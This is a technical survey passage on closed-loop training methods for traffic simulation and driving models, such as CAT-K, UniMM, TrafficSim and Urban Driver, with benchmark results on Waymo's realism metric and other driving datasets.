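Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, kept the targets of Data as Demonstrator but changed the rollouts. Their method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), lets the model make its own errors while steering each rollout towards what the recorded road users did:

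1. Train the model by behaviour cloning until it stops improving.
2. Take a recorded scene and place every road user at its recorded starting position.
3. For each road user, find the *K* movements that the model considers most likely.
4. Of these *K*, carry out the one that ends closest to the recorded next position.
5. As the target for this step, store the movement that ends closest to the recorded next position out of the whole vocabulary.
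6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the end of the scene. Then train the model to predict the stored targets from the situations that the rollout reached.
7. Continue with other scenes, always using the updated model.

The rollout movement *c_t* and the target *ĉ_t* come from the same comparison over different sets:

$$c_t=\underset{c\,\in\,\text{top }K}{\arg\min}\;d\big(f(s_t,c),\,\hat{s}_{t+1}\big)\qquad\hat{c}_t=\underset{c\,\in\,V}{\arg\min}\;d\big(f(s_t,c),\,\hat{s}_{t+1}\big)$$

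Here *f*(*s_t*, *c*) is the position that movement *c* leads to from the current state *s_t*, *ŝ*_{t+1} is the recorded next position, and *V* is the vocabulary. The distance *d* is the average distance between corresponding corners of the two vehicles' outlines, so it also reflects differences in direction.

For example, consider a vocabulary of only three movements and a recorded driver who turns left:

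| Movement | Model's probability | Distance from the recorded next position |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 55% | 1.2 m |
| Gentle left | 35% | 0.5 m |
| Sharp left | 10% | 0.1 m |

With *K* = 2, the candidates are straight on and gentle left. The rollout takes the gentle left because it ends closer to the recorded position, while the target is the sharp left. The car is now half a metre from where the driver was, after an action to which the model gave high probability. The next target trains the model to steer back, which is reasonable because the car is making the same turn as the driver.

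With *K* = 1, the rollout always takes the most likely movement, so the car goes straight. With *K* = 3, it takes the sharp left and follows the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows, which is ordinary behaviour cloning. *K* therefore controls how far the model's predictions can take the rollout from the recording.

CAT-K chooses movements one step at a time. Comparing all complete rollouts made from likely movements and picking the one closest to the recording would be ideal, but with 32 candidates at each of 16 steps, one road user alone has about 10²⁴ possible rollouts. CAT-K also needs a well-trained starting model, because the rollout can't follow a driver who turns left if left turns are never among the model's *K* most likely movements.

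### Comparing rollouts from one base model

Zhang and colleagues started with SMART-tiny, a model with 7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,048 movements. They trained it with behaviour cloning for 32 passes through the data, then trained copies of it in different ways for five more passes. They tested all of them on the same 880 validation scenes, using the 2024 version of the metric.

| Further training | Realism score |
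|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Noise around the recording, as in Trajeglish | 0.7562 |
| Noise around the recording, as in SMART | 0.7556 |
| Rollouts that draw from the 5 likeliest movements | 0.6478 |
| The same, without rollouts that stray too far | 0.6860 |
| Rollouts that draw from the 5 likeliest, favouring closer ones | 0.7058 |
| Rollouts that always take the likeliest movement | 0.6361 |
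| CAT-5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-16 | 0.7604 |
| CAT-32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-64 | 0.7602 |

Training on ordinary rollouts, drawn from the five likeliest movements, sharply lowered the motion, interaction and map scores. It brought a strong learned model down to about the level of SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO on the 2024 test scenes. Ordinary rollouts can take the wrong turn and then receive targets that lead back across the junction.

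Discarding the rollouts that strayed furthest recovered only a third of the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that no single distance limit suits every situation. A car at 20 metres a second covers two metres in a tenth of a second, but an error of two metres could put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a kerb. A strict limit also wastes most of the rollouts.

Always taking the most likely movement did even worse. If 60% of drivers go straight at a junction, the model's car might go straight in every training rollout. In the other 40% of scenes, the recorded driver turned, so training teaches the model to move sideways off a reasonable path. The model learns a mixture of going straight and turning that no driver would produce.

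Noise around the recording avoids this problem because the car stays near the recorded path, but it didn't help either, and larger amounts clearly lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors put the model in situations it would rarely reach on its own and leave out many that it does reach. This fits their observation that SMART's noise had helped a model trained on a different dataset, nuPlan, but not one trained on Waymo's recordings. The result doesn't contradict the experiments in which noise during demonstrations helped robots, because the experts there responded to each disturbance, while the targets here are computed only from distances.

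Two further comparisons help to separate the effect of staying close to the recording from that of following the model. In the first, rollouts chose from the model's 32 most likely movements. Always taking the one closest to the recording, as CAT-32 does, scored 0.7616, while drawing at random with a preference for closer movements scored 0.7229. In the second, rollouts chose from the five movements closest to the recording. Choosing by the model's probabilities scored 0.7596, and choosing by distance scored 0.7562.

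Staying close to the recording therefore matters far more than following the model. It prevents a drop of more than 0.1 in the score, while errors that resemble the model's own raise it by only a few thousandths. CAT-5's poor score fits this explanation. The vocabulary contains many similar movements, so the five most likely may all belong to the same manoeuvre, leaving no way to follow a driver who chose another.

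The small differences are uncertain. Ahmadi and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.0003 for similar models on all 44,097 validation scenes. With 880 scenes, the standard error would be about 0.002, nearly as large as CAT-32's lead of 0.0026 over more behaviour cloning. The differences are more reliable than this suggests because all the models were tested on the same scenes, and Zhang and colleagues found consistent differences when they repeated some of their evaluations on the full validation set. Still, we can't tell from the table which value of *K* between 16 and 64 is best.

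### How large is the gain?

The full test set gives a clearer estimate. Zhang and colleagues took first place on the 2024 leaderboard with a small model that beat a version of SMART about 14 times its size. They also report an unsubmitted result from a version of the small model that they tuned carefully but trained only in open loop.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Realism score (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
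| SMART-tiny, original entry | 7 million | Open loop | 0.7591 |
| SMART-large | 102 million | Open loop | 0.7614 |
| SMART-tiny, retuned | 7 million | Open loop | 0.7671 |
| SMART-tiny with CAT-K | 7 million | Open loop, then closed loop | 0.7702 |

The CAT-K model is 0.0111 ahead of the original small model, but 0.0080 of this came from better open-loop training. A new vocabulary of movements, built from more recordings, contributed substantially. The retuned small model, with 7 million parameters, beats the 102-million-parameter model without any closed-loop training, so the CAT-K model's lead over the larger model is weak evidence for CAT-K itself.

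The remaining 0.0031 is a better estimate of what CAT-K adds. It is about ten times the standard error for a test of this size and larger than the 0.0023 that separated the original small and large models. All nine features improved. The extra training took only about a day on eight graphics processors, with each pass taking 2.6 hours instead of the 1.7 hours for behaviour cloning. The gain is much smaller than the loss that unsuitable rollouts can cause.

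### When the model controls only one car

Rollouts were less risky when the model had to drive one car well rather than simulate everyone's behaviour. For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with 16 possible continuous movements, which the model predicts anew at each step. In the test, the car always took the most likely one. The results again come from 880 scenes, and the last column gives the average distance from the recorded path.

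| Further training | Collisions | Leaving the road | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.36 m |
| Rollouts that always take the likeliest movement | 4.3% | 1.4% | 1.18 m |
| Rollouts that draw from the 3 likeliest, favouring closer ones | 4.1% | 0.7% | 1.32 m |
| CAT-3 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 1.31 m |
| CAT-8 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 1.68 m |

Training on any of the rollouts that gave the model much freedom reduced collisions by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues explain that the behaviour of one self-driving car varies less than that of a mixture of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so the recorded path is more often a suitable target. The test also requires only one good path, so a model can do well on it even if it has lost some variety.

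CAT-3's clearest advantage is that its car left the road less often than the cars trained on ordinary rollouts. It also left the road 34% less often than the starting model, but that is a drop from roughly five cases to three in 880 scenes. Training on rollouts that always took the likeliest movement brought the car closest to the recorded path on average, but made it leave the road more than twice as often as the starting model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to averaging between different manoeuvres.

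The choice of *K* mattered more here than in traffic simulation. With *K* = 8, half the candidates were available at each step, and the car had more collisions than before the extra training.

### The benchmark in 2026

Waymo has changed the metric several times. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* dates the first revision, which made the calculation of collisions and road departures more accurate, to 5 December 2023. Later changes smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration and rounded the vehicle outlines used to detect collisions. In 2025, Waymo added a measure of red-light violations and restricted the time-to-collision measure to vehicles.

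Scores from different versions are not comparable. Papers from different years list the following scores for MVTE, the winner of the 2023 challenge:

| Version of the metric | Score of MVTE |
|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | 0.517 |
| Revised, December 2023 | 0.645 |
| 2024 | 0.730 |
| 2025 weights | 0.747 |

Waymo's *Challenges* reports that there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries. Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated the scores of leading models with the 2025 weights. Because earlier versions of the metric had not measured red-light violations, Ahmadi and colleagues assumed a perfect result on this feature for every model. Their own method, RLFTSim, which uses the realism metric as a reward, scored 0.7867. TrajTok, another model that predicts motion tokens, scored 0.7861, and SMART-tiny with CAT-K scored 0.7856. The open-loop SMART-tiny that Ahmadi and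 colleagues had retrained as their starting point scored 0.7824.

CAT-K thus remains close to the top, but the leading methods' scores are only about a thousandth apart. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) starts from SMART and CAT-K models and trains them further on their own rollouts. Another method, RoaD, has matched CAT-K without recovery targets.

"Open loop" can describe how a model is trained or how it generates simulations, and the difference matters when comparing scores. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7145 on the 2025 leaderboard for a model that does both in open loop. The model trails the leaders mainly on collisions and leaving the road, a pattern consistent with accumulating errors, according to the paper. Open-loop training alone can't explain the gap, because the retrained SMART-tiny also learned in open loop and scored far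 higher. SMART takes in the simulated scene again every half second, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the metric. A high realism score also doesn't mean safe driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a SMART model trained with CAT-K to agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The SMART model scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. Some collisions belong in a realistic simulation, because people do crash. A model could also avoid causing any collisions by never moving.

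## Driving experiments: how training on rollouts can create shortcuts

A procedure that keeps training rollouts close to a recording has to use the recording while it builds them. CAT-K compares possible movements only with the next recorded position, so it uses nothing recorded after the moment the model predicts next. A procedure that uses later positions can put information about the future into the model's inputs, and the model may then learn a shortcut that works only in training. In *UniMM*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found and removed this problem in models of simulated traffic.

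### Candidate paths and time spans

The models are *mixture models*, which predict several candidate paths for each road user and a probability for each path. To simulate traffic, the model draws one candidate according to these probabilities, carries out its first half second and predicts again. During training, the candidate *z*\* closest to the recorded future is the winner, and the loss is

$$L=-\log q(z^{*}\mid x)-\log m(y\mid z^{*},x)$$

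where *x* is the input (the map and everyone's past movements) and *y* is the recorded future. The first term raises *q*, the probability that the model gives to the winner. The second raises *m*, the likelihood of the recorded future under the winner's path, by moving that path towards the recording. The losing paths stay where they are, so they can go on representing other manoeuvres.

Lin and colleagues tested two main versions. One predicts six paths freely. The other selects one of 2,048 *anchors*, which are typical paths obtained by grouping recorded ones, and adjusts it. In that version, the winner is the anchor closest to the recording before any adjustment. SMART's vocabulary of movements is a special case, with anchors half a second long and no adjustment.

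Paths longer than half a second improve realism, even though the simulation uses only the first half second of each. When the six-path model trained on recordings alone, its realism score was 0.695 with half-second paths, 0.739 with 2-second paths, 0.741 with 4-second paths and 0.735 with 8-second paths. Lin and colleagues suggest that a longer path provides more training signal, but that a very long one focuses training on the distant future, which the simulation never uses.

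They then added rollouts, using a procedure based on Data as Demonstrator:

1. Run the current model from the start of a recorded scene.
2. For each road user, pick the candidate that best matches the recorded future.
3. Carry out its first half second, and put this movement in place of the recorded one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new predictions to build up an altered past.
5. Train the model to predict the recorded future from the altered past.

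If the chosen path is too far from the recording, the procedure keeps the recorded movement for that step. The result depends on three time spans:

- The *prediction span* is how far ahead each candidate path extends.
- The *matching span* is how much of the recorded future the procedure compares with the candidates in step 2.
- The replanning interval is always half a second here.

### How the past can reveal the future

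Comparing whole paths makes the matching span equal to the prediction span. Suppose both spans are 4 seconds and the model has to predict what happens between second 2 and second 6. The table shows how the procedure chose each piece of the past that the model receives.

| Piece of the past | Part of the recording used to choose it | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 0 to 4 s | 2 s |
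| 0.5 to 1 s | 0.5 to 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 1 to 5 s | 3 s |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 1.5 to 5.5 s | 3.5 s |

For example, a recorded driver might keep a steady speed for 3 seconds and then brake for a merging car. At 1.5 seconds, the model generates two candidates, one that keeps a steady speed and one that slows gently to a stop. The stopping candidate better matches the next 4 seconds of the recording, so the rollout follows it for half a second. At 2 seconds, the model's input shows its own car already slowing slightly, although the recorded driver had not yet reacted. Over many examples, the model can learn to predict a stop from this slight slowing rather than from the merging car.

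A simulation has no recorded future to guide the choice. If the model happens to draw the steady candidate, its recent movement suggests that the road ahead is clear, and it may drive into the merging car. As with copied past actions, the model's own recent movement misleads it, but here the training rollouts created the misleading cue.

Setting the matching span to half a second fixes this. The piece from 1.5 to 2 seconds then depends only on the recording up to the 2-second mark, which has already passed when the model makes its prediction. The table shows the results for the six-path model with a prediction span of 4 seconds.

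| Training inputs | Realism | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.7409 | 0.4212 | 0.8047 | 0.8416 |
| Rollouts, 4-second matching | 0.7376 | 0.4450 | 0.7753 | 0.8563 |
| Rollouts, half-second matching | 0.7624 | 0.4718 | 0.8096 | 0.8679 |

With the leak, movement became more realistic but interaction became less so. This would be expected of a model that was exposed to its own small errors in training but learned to rely on its own past instead of on other road users. The overall score reflects little of the loss in interaction because the gains in movement and map scores nearly cancel it.

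### Choosing by one span and training by another

Removing the leak was not enough for the model with anchors. The rollouts now selected a candidate based on its first half second, but the loss still selected the winner based on all 4 seconds. Lin and colleagues call this problem *off-policy learning*, the reinforcement learning term for training a policy on data from a different policy.

Suppose a recorded car goes straight for half a second and then turns left. One anchor goes straight throughout, while another bends left from the start. The straight anchor matches the first half second better, so the training rollout follows it. The left-bending anchor matches the full 4 seconds better, so the loss raises its probability. In a simulation, the model then often chooses the left-bending anchor and reaches positions that the training rollouts didn't include, so covariate shift returns even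 though the model was trained on rollouts.

| Training of the model with anchors | Realism | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.7570 | 0.4546 | 0.8072 |
| Rollouts, with the leak | 0.7475 | 0.4774 | 0.7828 |
| Rollouts, no leak, mismatched spans | 0.7504 | 0.4727 | 0.7947 |
| The same, with probabilities retrained | 0.7577 | 0.4566 | 0.8086 |
| Rollouts, no leak, both choices by half a second | 0.7666 | 0.4997 | 0.8059 |

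To test the diagnosis, Lin and colleagues froze the mismatched model and trained only a new component that assigns the probabilities, choosing the winner over a half-second span (fourth row). That recovered part of the lost performance. Training the whole model with aligned spans worked better, and the paths could still be 4 seconds long. Nearly all of the final improvement over training on recordings is in movement, while interaction is about the same.

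Aligning the spans slightly lowered the six-path model's score, from 0.7624 to 0.7583. The path that best matches the first half second may be far from the recording by the fourth second, which makes it harder to adjust. The six-path model can also reshape its paths freely, so it depends less on choosing the right candidate.

These comparisons used only 150 validation scenes and models trained on a fifth of the data. Ahmadi and colleagues found a standard error of about 0.0003 on the full validation set, which scales up to roughly 0.005 for 150 scenes. The six-path model's drop from 0.7409 to 0.7376 is therefore too small to show that leaking rollouts are worse than no rollouts, but its rise of 0.0248 when the leak was removed is about five times the standard error. The fall in interaction is also convincing because it appeared in both models, and all the comparisons used the same scenes.

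Lin and colleagues retrained four final versions on all the data and tested them on the full validation set, where their scores differed from those on the small test by less than 0.003. None of the four was trained on unaltered recordings or on leaking rollouts, so the full test doesn't repeat the main comparisons. The best version scored 0.7684 on the 2024 test scenes, close to CAT-K's 0.7702.

### Rounded recordings: open loop or closed loop?

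Lin and colleagues argue that many leading traffic models already train in closed loop. For example, SMART rounds recordings into tokens step by step, which amounts to the rollout procedure above with half-second matching and unadjusted anchors.

To measure the effect, they trained a model of this kind with and without the altered past. It scored 0.6666 when trained on exact recordings and 0.7591 when trained on sequences of tokens. A model trained on exact positions receives unfamiliar inputs as soon as it moves in rounded steps, even if it always chooses the best available movement. Adjusting the anchors reduces the rounding, and the altered past then raised the score by less, from 0.7361 to 0.7674.

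Zhang and colleagues' CAT-K paper describes SMART and similar models as trained by open-loop behaviour cloning, so the two papers use different names for the same inputs.

| Training inputs | Does the network influence them? | Term in the CAT-K paper | Term in *UniMM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recordings | No | Open loop | Open loop |
| Recordings rounded step by step | No | Open loop | Closed loop |
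| The network's own predictions, chosen to stay near the recording | Yes | Closed loop | Closed loop |

The choice of label changes how large the benefit of closed-loop training appears to be. Going from the first row to the second prepares a model for rounding errors, and this raised the score by 0.09 in Lin and colleagues' token model. Going from the second to the third also prepares the model for errors in its own choices, and this added about 0.003 in CAT-K's test against a carefully tuned baseline.

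If closed-loop training means training on the model's own rollouts, rounding doesn't qualify, because any network would receive the same inputs. Three of the four final *UniMM* models don't qualify either, for the same reason. To save time, Lin and colleagues used unadjusted anchors as the movements in the rollouts, so they didn't have to run the network to generate them. For the model with 4-second paths, this cut training from about 46 hours to 16, and the score was 0.7686 instead of 0.7666, a difference well within the uncertainty. Only the six-path model trained on movements that its own network had predicted.

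*Hi-FLoop* (2026) classifies closed-loop methods by their learning signal, the source of their states, and how far gradients propagate through the rollout, which is more precise than using a single label.

### Keeping each candidate to its own rollout

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) studied a model that predicts one car's path for the next 6 seconds. Like *UniMM*, it predicts several candidates with probabilities. The first prediction starts from the recorded situation, and training picks the candidate closest to the recorded path. The car follows that candidate for 2 seconds, and then the model predicts again from the position the car has reached. This repeats at 4 seconds. The target is always the rest of the recorded path, and the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

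Each candidate learns only from positions it has itself driven the car to. If candidate 3 wins at the start, the rollout continues with candidate 3 and the loss adjusts only candidate 3's later paths. The recording no longer affects the rollout after this first choice, but the choice makes the car likely to begin the same manoeuvre as the driver, which reduces target mismatch.

Yadav and colleagues compared keeping a fixed candidate with choosing the closest candidate again at each new prediction, which meant that one candidate could be trained from a position that another had produced. When the trained models replanned every half second on nuScenes, the most probable path ended 12.5 metres from the recorded position with repeated choice and 7.9 metres with a fixed candidate. Repeated choice also led to more collisions (3.5% against 3.1%). With replanning every 2 seconds, it led to fewer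 collisions (1.9% against 2.4%), although its paths were less accurate.

*UniMM* chooses a new candidate every half second in training and does well. The results may differ because *UniMM* also draws a new candidate at every step of a simulation, whereas Yadav and colleagues follow each candidate separately from beginning to end in their tests. In both cases, the successful training rollouts choose candidates on the same schedule as the rollouts used after training.

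The main experiments compared this training with open-loop training of the same networks. The table shows results over 6 seconds with replanning every half second, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Collisions, open loop | Collisions, closed loop | Leaving the road, open loop | Leaving the road, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
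| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

When the models made a single 6-second prediction without replanning, open-loop and closed-loop training gave similar results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. With frequent replanning on nuScenes, the collision rates were indistinguishable for the first 1.5 seconds and then diverged. Both findings suggest that closed-loop training reduced compounding error rather than simply improving every prediction. Some compounding error remained, because the closed-loop models still had more collisions when they replanned every half second than every 2 seconds.

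The gains may be smaller on Argoverse 2 because its recordings have ten positions per second instead of two. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the more frequent positions constrain the paths more tightly, so the open-loop model drifts less. Argoverse 2 also lacks exact vehicle sizes, which makes its collision and road-departure figures less precise.

On nuScenes, changes in acceleration exceeded the comfort limit 0.10% of the time after closed-loop training, compared with 0.44% without it, even though training a car to return to the recorded path could make it swerve or brake abruptly. The tests provide less evidence about interaction, because the other vehicles didn't react. Yadav and colleagues also tried predicting those vehicles' movements, but they fixed the final positions in advance, and the vehicles still mostly repeated the recording.

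The choice of candidate might also leak information about the recorded future. Training compares all 6 seconds of each candidate with the recording, then feeds the first 2 seconds of the closest one back to the model, as in the *UniMM* setup that caused the shortcut. The effect may be milder here because each candidate also continues its own manoeuvre when the model is in use, but Yadav and colleagues did not test for it.

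### Gradients through a rollout

Training adjusts a network's parameters according to the *gradient*, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. In a rollout, a parameter can affect a later loss in two ways. Let *θ* be the parameters, *s*₁ the position that the car reaches after the first prediction, and *ℓ*₂ the loss of the second prediction. Then

$$\frac{d\ell_2}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial\theta}$$

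The first term improves the second prediction from the position the car has reached. The second term changes the first prediction so that the car reaches a position where the second loss is lower. Yadav and colleagues cut the gradient between predictions, which removes the second term. The rollout still moves the car, but training treats its new position as fixed.

The second term can be useful. If a car brakes too late, the best correction may be to brake earlier, and only this term connects the collision to the earlier decision. But it also lets the model reduce its loss without learning to recover. Suppose the model predicts every 2 seconds in training. It could learn paths that are slightly off at half a second and one second but reach a convenient position at 2 seconds. If it then has to replan every half second, it must start from those intermediate positions, where it has had little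 practice.

Yadav and colleagues tested for such an effect by training models with replanning intervals of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds and running each at intervals from 0.5 to 6 seconds. When gradients ran through the whole rollout, every model had its lowest collision rate at the interval used in training. When the gradients were cut, the models did best at shorter intervals than they had trained on. For example, the model trained at 2 seconds had the fewest collisions when it replanned every second or more often. With a longer training interval, errors have more time to build up between predictions, and less of the recorded path is left to learn from after each drift.

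These results show that passing gradients through the rollout tied the model to one replanning interval. Yadav and colleagues' explanation is that the model makes its next input easy instead of learning to recover. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not measure whether the earlier predictions had changed in this way. The model would probably specialize somewhat even without a shortcut, because the full gradient optimizes the combined result of several predictions at one interval.

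How much a gradient helps also depends on which connection it passes through and on what the model can observe. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) studies policies trained through simulated physics. Gradients through the policy's memory improved learning when the policy received a noisy measurement of its speed or none at all, but cutting them barely hurt learning when it received its exact speed.

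### What TrafficSim and Urban Driver gained

Two earlier driving systems were trained by passing gradients through the simulation, and their papers report large improvements. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) trained a model of all road users in a scene by running it for 12 simulated seconds. In the first 8 seconds, an additional network that receives the recorded future as input guides the choice of behaviour, so the rollout stays close to the recording. The loss gradually shifts from matching the recording to avoiding collisions. The last 4 seconds have no recorded targets, so only the collision penalty applies.

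The table compares versions of the model. "Collisions" is the share of road users involved in a collision over 12 seconds, and "violations" is the rate of leaving the permitted road area or running a red light.

| Length of each plan | Rollouts in training | Collision penalty | Collisions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | No | No | 5.92% | 10.19% |
| 5 s | No | No | 2.32% | 3.43% |
| 0.5 s | Yes | No | 1.28% | 3.30% |
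| 5 s | Yes | No | 0.60% | 3.02% |
| 5 s | Yes | Yes | 0.50% | 2.77% |

Longer plans alone more than halved the number of collisions, which agrees with the benefit of longer paths in *UniMM*. Training on rollouts reduced collisions much further, while the collision penalty added little. But the versions without rollouts also lacked gradients through time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradients and how much from the new inputs. The guiding network could also leak information about the future, although the loss penalizes it for choices the model would not make without seeing the recording.

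TrafficSim did best when it replanned every half second, as it had in training. Its collision rate rose from 0.50% to 0.85% when it replanned every second and to 0.96% when it replanned every 2 seconds. This resembles the dependence on one interval that Yadav and colleagues found, but vehicles that replan less often also react later to each other, which would raise collisions in any model.

*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner test of the gradients. It trains a policy for one car on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto. The simulator replays the recorded scene and, after each of the car's actions, recalculates where everything is relative to the car. The policy runs for 32 steps. The first 20 only take the car to situations the policy reaches by itself, and the loss and gradients use the remaining 12.

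One of the comparison methods used the same rollouts but cut the gradients between steps. The table gives events per 1,000 miles in simulation, averaged over three training runs. "Leaving the path" means being more than 2 metres to the side of the recorded path.

| Training | Collisions | Leaving the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,471 | 1,618 | 3,091 |
| Behaviour cloning with perturbed positions | 483 | 82 | 567 |
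| Rollouts, gradients cut | 198 | 141 | 341 |
| Rollouts, gradients passed through | 162 | 97 | 260 |

Most of the improvement over behaviour cloning came without gradients through time. Perturbing the recorded positions removed over four fifths of the events, and training on rollouts with cut gradients reduced the remainder by 40%. Passing gradients through time then lowered the total by a further 24%. Most of the collisions were from behind, and some may occur only because replayed cars can't react.

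The gradients were more useful when Scheel and colleagues added a penalty for strong acceleration. With a medium penalty, the policy trained with full gradients exceeded the comfort limit 4,670 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 15,546 times for the policy trained with the gradients cut. The two policies had similar totals for collisions and departures. Smooth driving depends on the sequence of actions, so an earlier action may have to change to make a later one comfortable.

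The advantage did not hold in every setting. In the experiments with penalties, which discarded only the first 5 steps of each rollout instead of 20, the version with cut gradients had fewer collisions, both without any penalty (1,654 against 2,055) and when the loss penalized collisions directly. Both figures are about ten times those in the main table. For this policy, starting the loss from situations it had reached on its own mattered far more than passing gradients through the rollout.

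Scheel and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yadav and colleagues, because the Urban Driver policy chose a new action at every step in both training and testing, so the results could not show any effect of changing the interval between actions. Yadav and colleagues group *UniMM* with these two systems as a method that uses differentiable simulation. But Lin and colleagues describe generating the rollouts first and then training on them, and in the versions that use only preset anchors, gradients cannot flow back to the network through the altered past.

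## Simulation studies that score rollouts instead of supplying targets

Training can let the model run freely instead of steering it back to the recording. A program scores each rollout, and training makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. If the recorded driver turned left but the model's car went straight on, the car can still score well by driving sensibly along the road it took, which avoids target mismatch. But a score doesn't show what the right action would have been, so training has to find that out by comparing rollouts.

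### Rewards and discriminators

A reward comes from a fixed formula, such as a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. A typical update works as follows:

1. Run the model several times from the start of a recorded scene, drawing each action according to the model's probabilities.
2. Calculate the reward of each rollout.
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the group.
4. Raise the probability of the actions in rollouts above the baseline, and lower it for rollouts below.
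5. Penalize the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

Without the penalty in step 5, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\sum_i (r_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where *r_i* is the reward of rollout *τ_i*, *b* is the baseline, *η* is the step size and *π_θ*(*τ_i*) is the probability of all the rollout's actions together. When a whole rollout shares one reward, sensible actions in a bad rollout also become less likely, and only many rollouts can average this out.

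Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns the reward:

1. Run the policy to collect rollouts.
2. Train the discriminator to output values near 1 for recorded behaviour and near 0 for rollouts.
3. Give each action in the rollouts a reward of −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's output.
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, then repeat from step 1.

An action's reward is 0.1 if *D* is 0.1 and 2.3 if *D* is 0.9. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find whatever differences remain. If it finds none, it outputs 0.5 everywhere.

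### A comparison on highways

In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues compared several training methods on nearly the same network. They used exiD, a set of drone recordings of German highway entries and exits, and cut 16 hours of traffic into 5,750 clips of up to 10 seconds. In the tests, the policy controlled all the vehicles, about 26 per clip. The simulator was differentiable, so gradients from the loss or the discriminator could flow back through the simulated movements.

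The table shows averages over five training runs. "Off the road" is the share of time steps spent off the road, and "speed mismatch" measures how much the distribution of simulated speeds differs from that of recorded speeds, with 0 meaning the two are identical. The discriminator results are for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution.

| Training | Collisions | Off the road | Distance from recording | Speed mismatch |
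|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written driving rules) | 0.80% | 0.00% | 5.31 m | 4.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m | 0.63 |
| Rollouts with recorded targets | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m | 0.20 |
| The same, with a collision penalty | 0.39% | 2.52% | 3.57 m | 3.24 |
| Discriminator and behaviour cloning | 1.70% | 2.95% | 1.95 m | 0.42 |
| Discriminator and recorded targets | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m | 0.08 |
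| The same, with a collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m | 0.23 |

Both kinds of closed-loop training beat behaviour cloning. Deterministic training with recorded targets also beat the discriminator combined with behaviour cloning, although Bitzer and colleagues caution that this depends on tuning and the data. Highway drivers have few distinct choices, so the recorded path usually remains a suitable target. In the CAT-K experiments, which included junctions and pedestrians, training on unrestricted rollouts with recorded targets seriously harmed performance.

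Adding a collision penalty to the best combination more than halved collisions, but the vehicles spent almost four times as long off the road. A vehicle can avoid a collision by leaving the road, and the penalty does not discourage that. Without the discriminator, the penalty's effect on collisions was smaller than the variation between training runs.

The researchers also trained policies to control one vehicle while the others replayed their recorded movements. When these policies then controlled every vehicle, most did worse than policies trained on all vehicles together. For the discriminator with recorded targets, collisions rose from 0.39% to 0.65% and time off the road from 0.59% to 1.59%. Replayed vehicles never make the policy's mistakes, so this training doesn't prepare the policy for vehicles that do. But policies trained with recorded targets and a collision penalty left the road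 less often after training among replayed vehicles.

### Rewards for token-based traffic models

Several groups have used rewards to fine-tune SMART, which predicts the movements of all road users as tokens. The realism score is an obvious choice of reward, but it describes a group of rollouts and doesn't show which of them raised it. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this in RLFTSim by recalculating the score with each rollout left out in turn. Suppose the score is 0.74 without the first of four rollouts, 0.76 without the second or the third, and 0.78 without the fourth. The average of the four scores is 0.76, so the first rollout gets a reward of +0.02, the fourth gets −0.02 and the other two get 0.

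They compared this reward with alternatives on the full validation set, where the standard error was about 0.0003.

| Reward | Realism score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.7804 |
| Realism score, leaving out one rollout at a time | 0.7830 |
| Realism score of each rollout alone | 0.7821 |
| Closeness to the recording | 0.7801 |
| Avoiding collisions and staying on the road | 0.7786 |
| Avoiding collisions, staying on the road and closeness | 0.7803 |

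Rewarding only safety made the simulations less realistic, and even the map score fell. This may be because realistic traffic includes some road users who leave the road, such as pedestrians on pavements, so a model that keeps everyone on the road would match the recordings less well.

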